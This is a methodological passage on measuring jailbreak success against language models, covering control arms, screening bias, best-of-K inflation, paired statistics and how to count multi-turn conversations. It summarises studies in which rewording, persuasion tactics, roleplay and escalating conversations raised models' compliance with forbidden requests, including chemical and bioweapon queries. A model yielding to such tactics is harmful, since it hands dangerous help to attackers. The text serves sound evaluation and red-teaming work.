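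The harmless arms also help show what kind of change the rewording caused. Suppose the assistant answers 8% of forbidden requests when they are direct and 32% when they are reworded. If it answers 95% of harmless requests in either form, the rewording has weakened its ability to distinguish forbidden requests from harmless ones. If the share of harmless requests it answers rises from 70% to 95%, the rewording may simply make it more likely to answer any request. The comparison is rough because a rate that starts at 95% has little room to rise.

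From the four arms alone, the tester can't tell whether a model complied because it didn't recognize the reworded request as harmful or because it accepted the context around it. The tester still needs the extra version that keeps the new wording but removes the new setting.

### Keeping everything else the same

Every trial must use the same model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), settings and filters. Companies update models without changing their public names, so the tester should run all the arms over the same period. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models in August 2026, only one of which had a fixed version. Anyone who repeats the test on the other eight will be testing whichever versions the companies offer at that time.

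Each trial also needs a fresh conversation, because earlier messages affect later replies. Jordan asked each model for a negative opinion about an institution, either as the first message or after the model had answered an innocent factual question on the same subject. Asking the innocent question first made all nine models less likely to give the opinion, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the opinion 29.8% of the time when asked in the first message and 0.3% of the time after the innocent question.

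The choice of control can therefore reverse a result. Jordan tested whether a model becomes more willing to grant a request after refusing a larger version of it. Haiku 4.5 granted 13.8% of requests after such a refusal, which is 16 points lower than for the same request in a fresh conversation but 13.5 points higher than after the innocent question. Jordan used the fresh conversation as the control, and calculated that using the innocent question instead would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

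Sending the requests in random order helps separate the effect of wording from changes during the test. If the tester sends all the direct requests in the morning and all the reworded ones in the afternoon, the effect of an update at noon will look like an effect of wording. Account history also carries over between conversations, so a morning of openly forbidden requests could lead a company such as OpenAI to treat the account as higher risk and apply stricter safeguards to the reworded requests. Random order spreads such changes roughly evenly across both kinds of request, and a record of the order lets the tester check whether refusals became more common during the test.

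The settings include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero, where replies hardly vary, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. For example, suppose an assistant makes a single choice between answering and refusing, and answers 10% of the time at its normal temperature. At zero it would always refuse, because it always takes the more probable option. The test would report an answer rate of 0% and miss the answers that users get at the normal temperature.

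### Keeping only the requests that the model refused

Many tests begin with a screen. The tester sends each direct request once, drops the requests that the model answers, since there is no refusal to get around, and rewords the rest. This screen makes the rate at which the model answers direct requests look like zero when it is actually higher.

Take a direct request that the assistant answers 10% of the time. It will probably refuse the first try, so the request will probably pass the screen. The tester then sends exactly the same words again. The second try still "gets past" the safeguard 10% of the time, because the first refusal changed nothing about the assistant. For ten more tries, the best-of-*K* formula gives

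1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 0.65.

If the tester sends ten rewordings instead of ten copies, and the rewording has no effect, the result will still be 65%. Compared with a supposed direct rate of 0%, that will look like a serious weakness.

Statisticians call the general problem regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* gives the example of blood pressure, where people with extreme readings on one occasion tend to be closer to the average on the next. Patients also tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, so many would improve even if the treatment were useless. Medical researchers therefore give a control group a placebo and measure how much that group improves. In a rephrasing test, repeating the direct request after the screen serves the same purpose.

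Refusals vary enough between repeated tries of the same request to affect this comparison. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Each response was judged a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 tries. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, verdicts differed across five tries for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature zero, they still differed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

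For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the verdict from repeated tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Instability also varied by subject. By Larsen's definition, 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A tester who screens with one try will therefore misjudge some subjects much more often than others. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may be more or less stable.

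A tester can still screen requests, as long as the screening results don't serve as the control. Jordan kept a request if Claude Opus 5 refused it in at least one of four tries, then measured the direct requests again as a separate arm of the experiment. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them in that arm and 65.8% after refusing a larger request, so the measured effect was 36.5 points. If Jordan had taken the screen as proof that the direct rate was zero, the effect would have appeared to be 65.8 points. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests that trials of pain treatments measure symptoms several times before treatment begins.

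Choosing requests by their results is a reasonable way to collect training examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) did this to train models to treat disguised requests like plain ones. The training set included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Within such a set, the model answers 0% of the plain requests and 100% of the disguised ones by construction, so neither rate is evidence about the model.

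### One try and many tries

The fair control for *K* rewordings is therefore *K* repeats of the direct request, with the same settings and judge. The tester can then compare the two one-try rates, and separately the two best-of-*K* rates. Comparing a best-of-*K* rate with a one-try rate mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of making more attempts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-4o answered 1% of harmful requests when asked directly, 57% when asked once in the past tense, and 88% at least once in 20 past-tense tries. Twenty direct tries at an average rate of 1% could reach 18% at most, so repeated tries explain only a small part of the rise from 1% to 88%.

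The words "at most" are necessary because the rate can differ between requests. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* is exact for one request with a fixed rate *p* and independent tries. For a set of requests, the result depends on how the answers are spread across them. The three book-club assistants below all have a one-try rate of 10%.

| How often the assistant answers | One-try rate | Best-of-10 rate |
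|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time on every request | 10% | 65% |
| 20% of the time on half the requests, never on the others | 10% | 45% |
| Every time on a tenth of the requests, never on the others | 10% | 10% |

Putting the average rate into the formula gives the first row, which is the upper limit. A tester who needs the real best-of-ten rate should send each request ten times and count.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how to predict the rate for a very large number of tries. They describe the spread of the individual rates with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When the number of tries *N* is large, the share of requests never answered shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries leaves about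 40% of those requests unanswered. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the rate for 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

An attack that does better on one try can do worse over many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that made random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first try but was ahead by the fifteenth. Testers therefore can't say which attack is stronger without specifying how many tries the attacker gets.

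#### A published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a well-known case in which two attack methods got very different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an older one, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

GCG searches automatically for a string of characters to add to a request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps, then took one reply to the final version. Their own method left the request alone and varied the model's settings. It used 49 combinations of settings with eight replies for each, which makes 392 replies per request. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge graded that one. The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-try rate. If a model answers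 a request only 1% of the time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

The 0.89 could reflect a real advantage over GCG, but the comparison can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which GCG counts as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate versions worked.

They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered by taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 combinations. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate kept rising with temperature. More randomness made the model less likely to answer many of the requests, but it raised the chance of an answer to others from practically zero to slightly above it. A small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of getting at least one answer in 49 tries.

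In a third experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues 50 times each, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack's best-of-50 success rate clearly has to be higher than the rate from 50 plain repeats before anyone can credit the attack's design.

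The 83% doesn't measure how dangerous Llama 2 was, because many of the 160 requests were harmless, as the same researchers showed, and the temperature was 2.0, far higher than normal. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They used a set of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates, and a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. With one try per request, Llama 2 7B answered none. With 100 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of them according to an AI judge, and to about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

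The 0% and the 50% are compatible. If each request had a 0.7% chance of being answered on any one try, about half would be answered at least once in 100 tries, but a single pass through all 50 requests would produce no answers about 70% of the time. The percentages are for Llama 2, a model from 2023. The arithmetic applies to any system whose replies vary, including current ones, although a newer model's rate may be so low that 100 tries produce no answers.

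Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting results for the unchanged requests twice, once with a single try and once with as many tries as the attack had. The single-try result shows how the model responds to someone who asks once, while the result with more tries shows how much of the attack's success comes from asking repeatedly.

#### Choosing the best rewording afterwards

Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for two different ways of summarizing a test that tries many styles of rewording. One is the share of requests for which at least one style worked, which rises with the number of styles. The other is the success rate of the single style that worked best over the whole set of requests.

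The highest rate among the styles also rises by chance, though more slowly. Suppose none of the twenty styles has any effect, and the assistant answers 8% of requests in each. With 200 requests, each style's measured rate has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the highest of the twenty will average about 11.6%. To avoid this, the tester can choose the style on one set of requests and measure its rate on another.

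*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report the results for every variant they ran. This takes little extra work, since they have usually run the variants already to pick one. It also shows whether a high success rate comes from one version that happened to work well or from a weakness that most rewordings would expose.

### A worked example with 200 requests

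Suppose the tester sends 200 unscreened forbidden requests to the book-club assistant, each once in its direct form and once reworded. Each request falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the assistant refuses the direct form and whether it refuses the reworded one.

| | Reworded: refused | Reworded: answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct: refused** | 130 | 54 | 184 |
| **Direct: answered** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
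| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The assistant answered 16 of the 200 direct requests (8%) and 64 of the reworded ones (32%). The difference is 24 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, give each request a score *d*. It is +1 if the assistant answered only the reworded version, −1 if it answered only the direct version, and 0 if it treated both alike. The mean score is the difference between the two rates:

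(54 − 6) / 200 = 0.24.

The variance of the scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Since +1 and −1 both have a square of 1, the mean of the squares is 60/200 = 0.30, and the variance is 0.30 − 0.24² = 0.2424. The standard error of the mean is

√(0.2424 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 17 to 31 points. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) gives the same variance in general form as [(*p*₀₁ + *p*₁₀) − *θ*²] / *n*. Here *p*₀₁ and *p*₁₀ are the shares of requests in the two cells where the results differ, *θ* is the difference between the rates, and *n* is the number of requests.

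A reader can't calculate this interval from the 8% and 32% alone. Hirji and Fagerland (2011) point out in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* that the reader also needs to know how the results pair up. If the assistant had also answered the reworded versions of all 16 requests it answered when asked directly, the interval would run from 18 to 30 points. If it had answered none of those 16 when reworded, the interval would run from 16 to 32 points. A report should therefore print how many requests the assistant answered in both forms, only in the direct form, only in the reworded form, and in neither.

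#### Why only 60 of the pairs count in the test

The tester can also check whether chance alone could produce such a difference. The usual method for paired yes-or-no results is the McNemar test, which uses only the 60 discordant pairs, those in which the model refused one version of the request but not the other.

The other 140 requests add equally to both sides. The 130 double refusals add nothing to either total of answers, and the 10 double answers add ten to each. If wording makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. So the question becomes how often 60 tosses of a fair coin would split 54 to 6 or more unevenly, which is about once in ten billion. For larger samples there is a simple approximation,

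*z* = (54 − 6) / √(54 + 6) ≈ 6.2,

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level.

The 140 concordant pairs still affect the size of the difference. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 requests that the assistant refuses in both forms. The coin-toss calculation stays the same, but the difference falls from 24 points to 4. A very small *p*-value can therefore go with a small effect, so the reader also needs the difference and its interval.

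In a small test, the version of the McNemar test used can determine whether the result is significant. Suppose there are eight discordant pairs, and in seven of them the model answers only the reworded request. The exact version gives *p* = 0.070, which is not significant at the 5% level. The mid-*p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives *p* = 0.039, which is. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and recommends the mid-*p* version. The exact test was much too conservative, while the mid-*p* test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The tester should choose the mid-*p* version before seeing the results.

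The test applies to the set of requests as a whole, so it doesn't show that wording caused all 54 answers in the upper right cell. The model might have answered some of those requests in direct form on a second try, just as it answered six others only in direct form. To find out which individual requests are sensitive to wording, the tester has to repeat both versions of each.

### Several rewordings of each request

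Suppose the tester writes five rewordings of each of the 200 requests. The resulting 1,000 trials are not independent, because an assistant that refuses one request for the murderer's name, for example, will probably refuse the other four. Statisticians call each group of related trials a cluster, and a calculation that ignores the clusters gives an interval that is too narrow.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each request to one score, the share of rewordings that the assistant answered minus the share of direct tries that it answered. If it answered three of the five rewordings and none of five direct tries, the score is 0.6. The tester then calculates the mean and standard error from the 200 scores, as in the worked example.

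Miller gives a formula that also works when some requests have more rewordings than others. If *d* is the difference for one rewording, *d̄* is the mean of all *n* differences, and *c* stands for a cluster,

SE = (1/*n*) × √( Σ_*c* [ Σ_(*i* in *c*) (*d*_(*i*,*c*) − *d̄*) ]² ).

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one cluster before squaring. The standard error therefore grows if the five rewordings of a request all deviate in the same direction, while deviations in opposite directions partly cancel.

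The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors with and without it for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in many languages, much as a request appears in several rewordings. For one model's score, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62. The effect is similar in Jordan's figures. Opus 5 received 60 requests ten times each in each condition. Jordan treated the 60 requests as the units and got an interval of 28 to 45 for the 36.5-point rise. Treating all 600 conversations per condition as independent would narrow the interval to about 31 to 42.

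Repeats and rewordings can't replace a large set of requests. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score comes partly from differences between requests and partly from chance variation in the replies, and more tries per request reduce only the second part. With 2,000 trials, a tester who wants a precise average difference will usually do better with 1,000 requests tried once in each form than with 200 tried five times in each form. The smaller set is better for measuring a best-of-five rate or finding the individual requests that are sensitive to wording.

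*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to tests that compare several models or kinds of rewording at once. It uses a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own baseline so that a few unusually easy requests aren't mistaken for a difference between models.

### When one answer is enough

A tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of attacks an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. If the book-club assistant names the murderer once, in reply to any wording, the publisher knows that the rule can fail and has an example to investigate. The request must actually ask for the ending and the answer must give it, but the tester doesn't need a control arm and can pick the most striking of 500 tries.

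The same example can't show how often the assistant fails, whether the rewording caused the failure, or whether another assistant is safer. These are claims about rates, so it matters a lot that the example was one of 500 tries. A tester who publishes a striking reply should also report how many tries were made and the results of the same number of direct requests.

A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the assistant refuses all 200 independent requests, the 95% upper limit is about 1.5%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. An assistant with that failure rate would still refuse all 200 requests 5% of the time. If 100,000 readers then each asked it for the ending once, in requests like those in the test, it would disclose the ending about 1,500 times.

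## Testing roleplay, persuasion and longer conversations

Roleplay, persuasion and extra turns of conversation all add material to a request, which synonym substitution does not. If a tester compares only the direct request with the roleplay version, a higher success rate for the roleplay could come from the scene, the longer message or a change in what is being asked for.

Changing what a request asks for can greatly affect whether models refuse it. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had refused at least some of the time, and replaced each with a request for an explanation of the same subject. The models answered 263 of the replacements in all four tries. If the change had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 that consistently. A tester who rewrites a request as a scene in which one character explains something to another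 can make the same switch without noticing.

Each technique therefore needs its own controls in addition to the direct request. The question "Who is the murderer?" is worded the same way in all the book-club versions below.

| Technique | Test | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | The assistant plays the novelist, and an old friend asks the question | The same scene, in which the friend asks who the detective is; an equally long description of the club's meeting room, followed by the question |
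| Persuasion | A message that praises the assistant, followed by the question | An equally long message that describes the assistant without praise, followed by the question |
| Several turns | Three exchanges that lead towards the ending, followed by the question | The question alone in a fresh conversation; three exchanges about the book's printing history, followed by the question |

### Roleplay

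The meeting-room description is a neutral frame, meaning ordinary text that assigns no character and tells no story. Suppose the assistant names the murderer in 8% of tries when asked directly, 30% after the neutral frame and 40% in the novelist scene. Of the 32-point rise in the novelist scene, 22 points come with any long introduction and only 10 are specific to the scene. Without the neutral frame, the tester would credit all 32 to the roleplay.

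The harmless question about the detective tests whether the assistant will answer within the scene. If it drops out of character and refuses even that question, it may be refusing roleplay in general, so its refusal to name the murderer is weak evidence that it follows the publisher's rule. An assistant playing a novelist may also make up a murderer who isn't in the book, so the tester needs to use novels whose endings they know to tell an invented answer from a real spoiler.

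### Persuasion

The clearest controlled test of persuasion comes from the University of Pennsylvania. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making six regulated chemicals. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one message that used the principle and a control message of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination 500 times, which makes

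3 models × 6 chemicals × 7 principles × 2 messages × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

The models gave at least partial help in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. The rate rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive message adds | Control | Persuasive | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
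| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has just answered a milder question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% | 22 |

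In the published examples for authority and unity, both messages set the same scene and contain the same question, and only the identity of the person asking differs. The control for commitment is the bare question with no scene. If those examples are typical, the authority message makes the models either more or less willing to help, depending on which control it is compared with. The models helped 47% of the time with the bare question, 25% when a stranger asked it within the scene, and 35% when the expert did. Comparing the expert with the stranger tests whether authority matters, while comparing the expert's message with the bare question tests whether an attacker would gain from using it.

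Commitment had the largest effect, but its control was the weakest because only the persuasive version contains an earlier exchange. The 36-point difference could come from the earlier agreement, the technical content of the earlier answer, or just having talked beforehand. Jordan's results are evidence against the last explanation, since an innocent earlier question cut how often GPT-5 mini gave an opinion from 46.0% to 11.5%. But asking for an opinion about an institution is quite different from asking for help with chemistry, so the commitment experiment still needs a control with a neutral earlier exchange.

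The 500 repeats nearly eliminate chance variation in the replies, but the study covers only six chemicals and seven pairs of messages, so it is narrower than the number of conversations implies. Meincke and colleagues chose chemicals that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, which left room for the rates to rise or fall. Because of that choice, 35.3% isn't an estimate of how often these models help with dangerous chemistry in general.

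The experiment used newer models to follow up on *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study in which persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance less than half as much on the newer models, but those models reason before answering and the requests were harder, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference came from better training.

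Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, and reports that they had to make some of the messages subtler as a result. If they chose the final wording after seeing earlier versions fail, the 16-point rise applies to persuasion that models tend not to detect, and more obvious attempts might have no effect or reduce compliance.

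In the Pennsylvania experiment, commitment raised GPT-5 mini's compliance by 33.1 points. Jordan's technique of asking for less after a refusal raised compliance by only 5.2 points on the same version of the model, which wasn't statistically significant, and lowered it by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A result for one persuasion technique on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict results for other techniques or models.

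### Emotional style

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested whether the emotional tone of a request matters. They took 512 harmful requests from three public sets and put each into eleven styles, including fearful, curious, polite, flattering and threatening. They did this in two ways. Templates placed the unchanged request inside a fixed emotional message, and GPT-4.1 also wrote a freer version in each style, with instructions to keep the meaning. Sixteen models answered at temperature zero, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. These are some of the success rates on the 200 requests from HarmBench:

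| Model | Original wording | Templates | Free rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Mean of all 16 | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% |

The styled columns almost certainly count a request as a success if any of the eleven styles worked. Every HarmBench rate for the individual models is a multiple of 0.5%, which is what a count out of 200 requests would give. Rates calculated from all 2,200 styled messages would usually fall between those multiples. Panda and Rai also report each style separately, and no single style succeeded more than 13.8% of the time on HarmBench. They take the increases to show that "at least one linguistic style" works where the original wording fails.

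The table therefore compares eleven tries with one. Eleven independent tries at the original rate could reach as much as

1 − (1 − 0.104)^11 ≈ 0.70,

so the average of 36.1% doesn't by itself show that emotion made any difference. The fair control would be eleven neutral paraphrases, since plain repeats hardly vary at temperature zero. Some of the individual results are harder to explain as the result of extra tries. Llama 3.2 3B started at 7.0%, so eleven tries could take it to 55% at most, and it reached 64.5%.

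The separate figures suggest that curious, fearful and compassionate wording works best, succeeding 12% to 14% of the time on HarmBench, while angry, scolding and threatening wording succeeds less than 5% of the time. This comparison is fairer because each style got the same number of tries. The contrast with neutral wording is less certain. On JailbreakHub, another of the sets, every style scored between 9.7% and 12.8%, while the original requests averaged 32%. Either all eleven styles made the models much more cautious, or successes were counted differently for the styles and the original requests.

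Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 turn the styled requests back into neutral ones, and they treat the fall in success rates as evidence that style was the cause. But if this step had removed only the style, the rates should have returned to roughly their original levels. For Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakHub, the original requests succeeded 49.4% of the time, the free rewrites 60.9% and the neutralized versions 7.0%. GPT-4.1 must have changed something else as well, perhaps making the requests vaguer or their harmful purpose clearer.

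### Several turns

The last message in a long conversation often makes no sense alone. If a reader has discussed two suspects and then asks "So which one?", the tester can't send that message in a fresh conversation as the control. The tester has to write out the full question, "Which of the two suspects is the murderer?", and use that wording in both conversations.

The neutral conversation should match the test in number of turns and approximate length, and the assistant should answer its questions without difficulty. The harmful question should still be asked on its own, because a neutral start made the models Jordan tested more cautious. In Jordan's tests, Opus 5's compliance rose by 36.5 points after a refusal of a larger version of the same request and by 16.8 points after a refusal on an unrelated subject, so nearly half the effect came from having refused anything at all.

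A tester can check whether splitting a request across several messages matters by sending the same content in a single message. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that identical content could get different results in one message and in several. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared a single message stating a harmful objective with a simulated conversation that built up to it, and all three models gave more harmful answers in the conversation. Because the single message revealed the whole objective, the difference combines the effect of splitting the request with the effect of hiding its purpose.

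Attackers who adapt to the replies also get extra chances, because they can retry a message, back up a few turns or start again with another plan. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attack methods under their original rules, with up to 50 interactions, and then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. One method's success rate against Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 23.9%, while another's barely changed. A control conversation therefore needs to allow as many retries and restarts as the attack.

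The longest conversations come from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had a second copy of each model play a persistent user who pursued one harmful aim, and a guard model labelled every reply. They tested three open models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the rate was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. (Their "depth 101" counts the messages from both sides.)

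Extra tries can't explain this fall, because each rate covers only the replies at one point in the conversation. If each reply were an independent try with the same chance of failure, the rate would stay level as the conversation went on. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length is the cause, since the user's messages, the earlier replies and the number of turns all change together. The simulated user may also have drifted towards different requests. A neutral conversation of 50 exchanges, followed by the original request, would show how much of the fall comes from length alone.

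### Cisco's tests of 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which the networking company Cisco published in May, is one of the largest comparisons of single-message and multi-turn attacks. It describes 30,090 single-message attacks and 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
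|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The tests had no matched control, because the single messages weren't the final requests from the conversations. Many of the single messages were already attacks that used paraphrase or impersonation, so the columns compare different attacks as well as different lengths. The difference in attacks may explain why all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the longer tests, although the earlier turns may also have made them more cautious. The figures are good evidence that a ranking based on single messages can fail to predict performance in conversations, but not that extra turns caused the ninefold rise in GPT-5.4's success rate.

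Conley and Chang make one closely matched comparison. Grok 4.1 Fast gave way to 88.30% of the multi-turn attacks with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on, in otherwise identical tests. Their comparison of attack strategies is less informative. Roleplay was the most successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 29.89%, but the least successful still reached 20.04%, and without a neutral frame for comparison, the results don't show how much the roles contributed.

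News reports attached a five-turn limit to these numbers. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and then gives the range of 8% to 88%. Conley and Chang's report doesn't state such a limit, and its range covers many subjects, including attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so 88% is not the success rate for questions about biological weapons. The tests also left out the filters and system prompts of finished products.

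The success rates are percentages of attacks, so they don't show how the successes were spread across conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 in each. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% could mean that every attack succeeded in about a quarter of its conversations, or that about one attack succeeded in every conversation. Attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the margins of error that Conley and Chang calculated from the number of attacks would be too narrow by a factor of about √4.8 ≈ 2.2.

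### How to count a conversation

Four short conversations with the book-club assistant can produce four different failure rates.

| Conversation | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| B | Refusal | Names the murderer | Refusal | Refusal |
| C | A clue from chapter 2 | A clue from chapter 4 | A clue from chapter 7 | A clue from chapter 9 |
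| D | Refusal | Refusal | Names the murderer | Names the murderer |

Three of the 16 replies name the murderer, so the rate per turn is 19%. If the tester judges only the last reply, one conversation in four fails (25%). If any disclosure counts, B and D both fail (50%). A reader may ask about each of the four clues in C, but together they fit only one suspect. If the tester counts what the reader knows at the end, C also fails and the rate is 75%.

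Judging only the last reply is hard to defend when the goal is to find out whether the model gave out harmful information, because a model that refuses in turn four may have already given it out in turn two. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) found that about 4% to 38% of conversations that broke the rules at some turn ended with an acceptable reply, depending on the attack, the request set and the judge. Judging only the last reply misses these conversations, and because their share varies by attack, it also distorts comparisons between attacks.

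For most purposes, testers should score each conversation as a whole and also record the turn on which the model first fails. In *PsychJail* (2026), which tested persuasion over as many as five turns, the median successful attack worked on the first turn. *ADVERSA* (2026) found the same pattern in a much smaller test, where three of the four failures in 15 conversations came in the first round. An attack that succeeds on the first turn doesn't depend on later turns, so it should be counted with the single-message results, even if the test is called "multi-turn".

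Some conversations stop early, for example because the connection fails. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends, can still use them. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues of up to ten turns. If *dᵢ* conversations fail for the first time at turn *i*, out of *nᵢ* that have reached that turn without failing, the estimated share that survive through turn *t* is

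*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ).

In a hypothetical set of 100 book-club conversations, the model reveals the murderer in 10 at turn one and in 18 of the remaining 90 at turn two. Twelve conversations then end early, and the model reveals the murderer in 6 of the remaining 60 at turn three. The share with no reveal is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so the model fails in about 35% of conversations within three turns. Leaving out the 12 that ended early would have given 34 out of 88, or 39%.

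The method assumes that the interrupted conversations would have gone like the others. That is reasonable when a connection is lost, but not when the company suspends the tester's account, as happened to GAO's auditors. The suspension may be a response to the conversation, so the tester should report suspensions separately. The horizontal axis also needs a label, because *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the same kind of curve against the number of attack strategies tried, which does not show how many turns each strategy took.

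#### Harm spread over several answers

Conversation C is the hardest to count. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for filters, which can approve every exchange while the session as a whole becomes unsafe. A tester can remove the reader's messages, since they may have supplied the decisive fact, and ask a judge whether someone who had only the assistant's answers would know who the murderer is.

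The control is to ask the same four questions in four fresh conversations. If the assistant gives all four clues there too, the long conversation didn't make it more willing to answer. In that case, a safeguard that checks only the current conversation wouldn't stop a reader who asks each question in a new one.

Judges who see one exchange at a time will miss some failures. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored each reply together with the user message just before it, and the average of these scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation. But a judge using this method can't tell what a reply means when that depends on earlier messages, as when the reply is "The second one" and the user listed the suspects three turns before.

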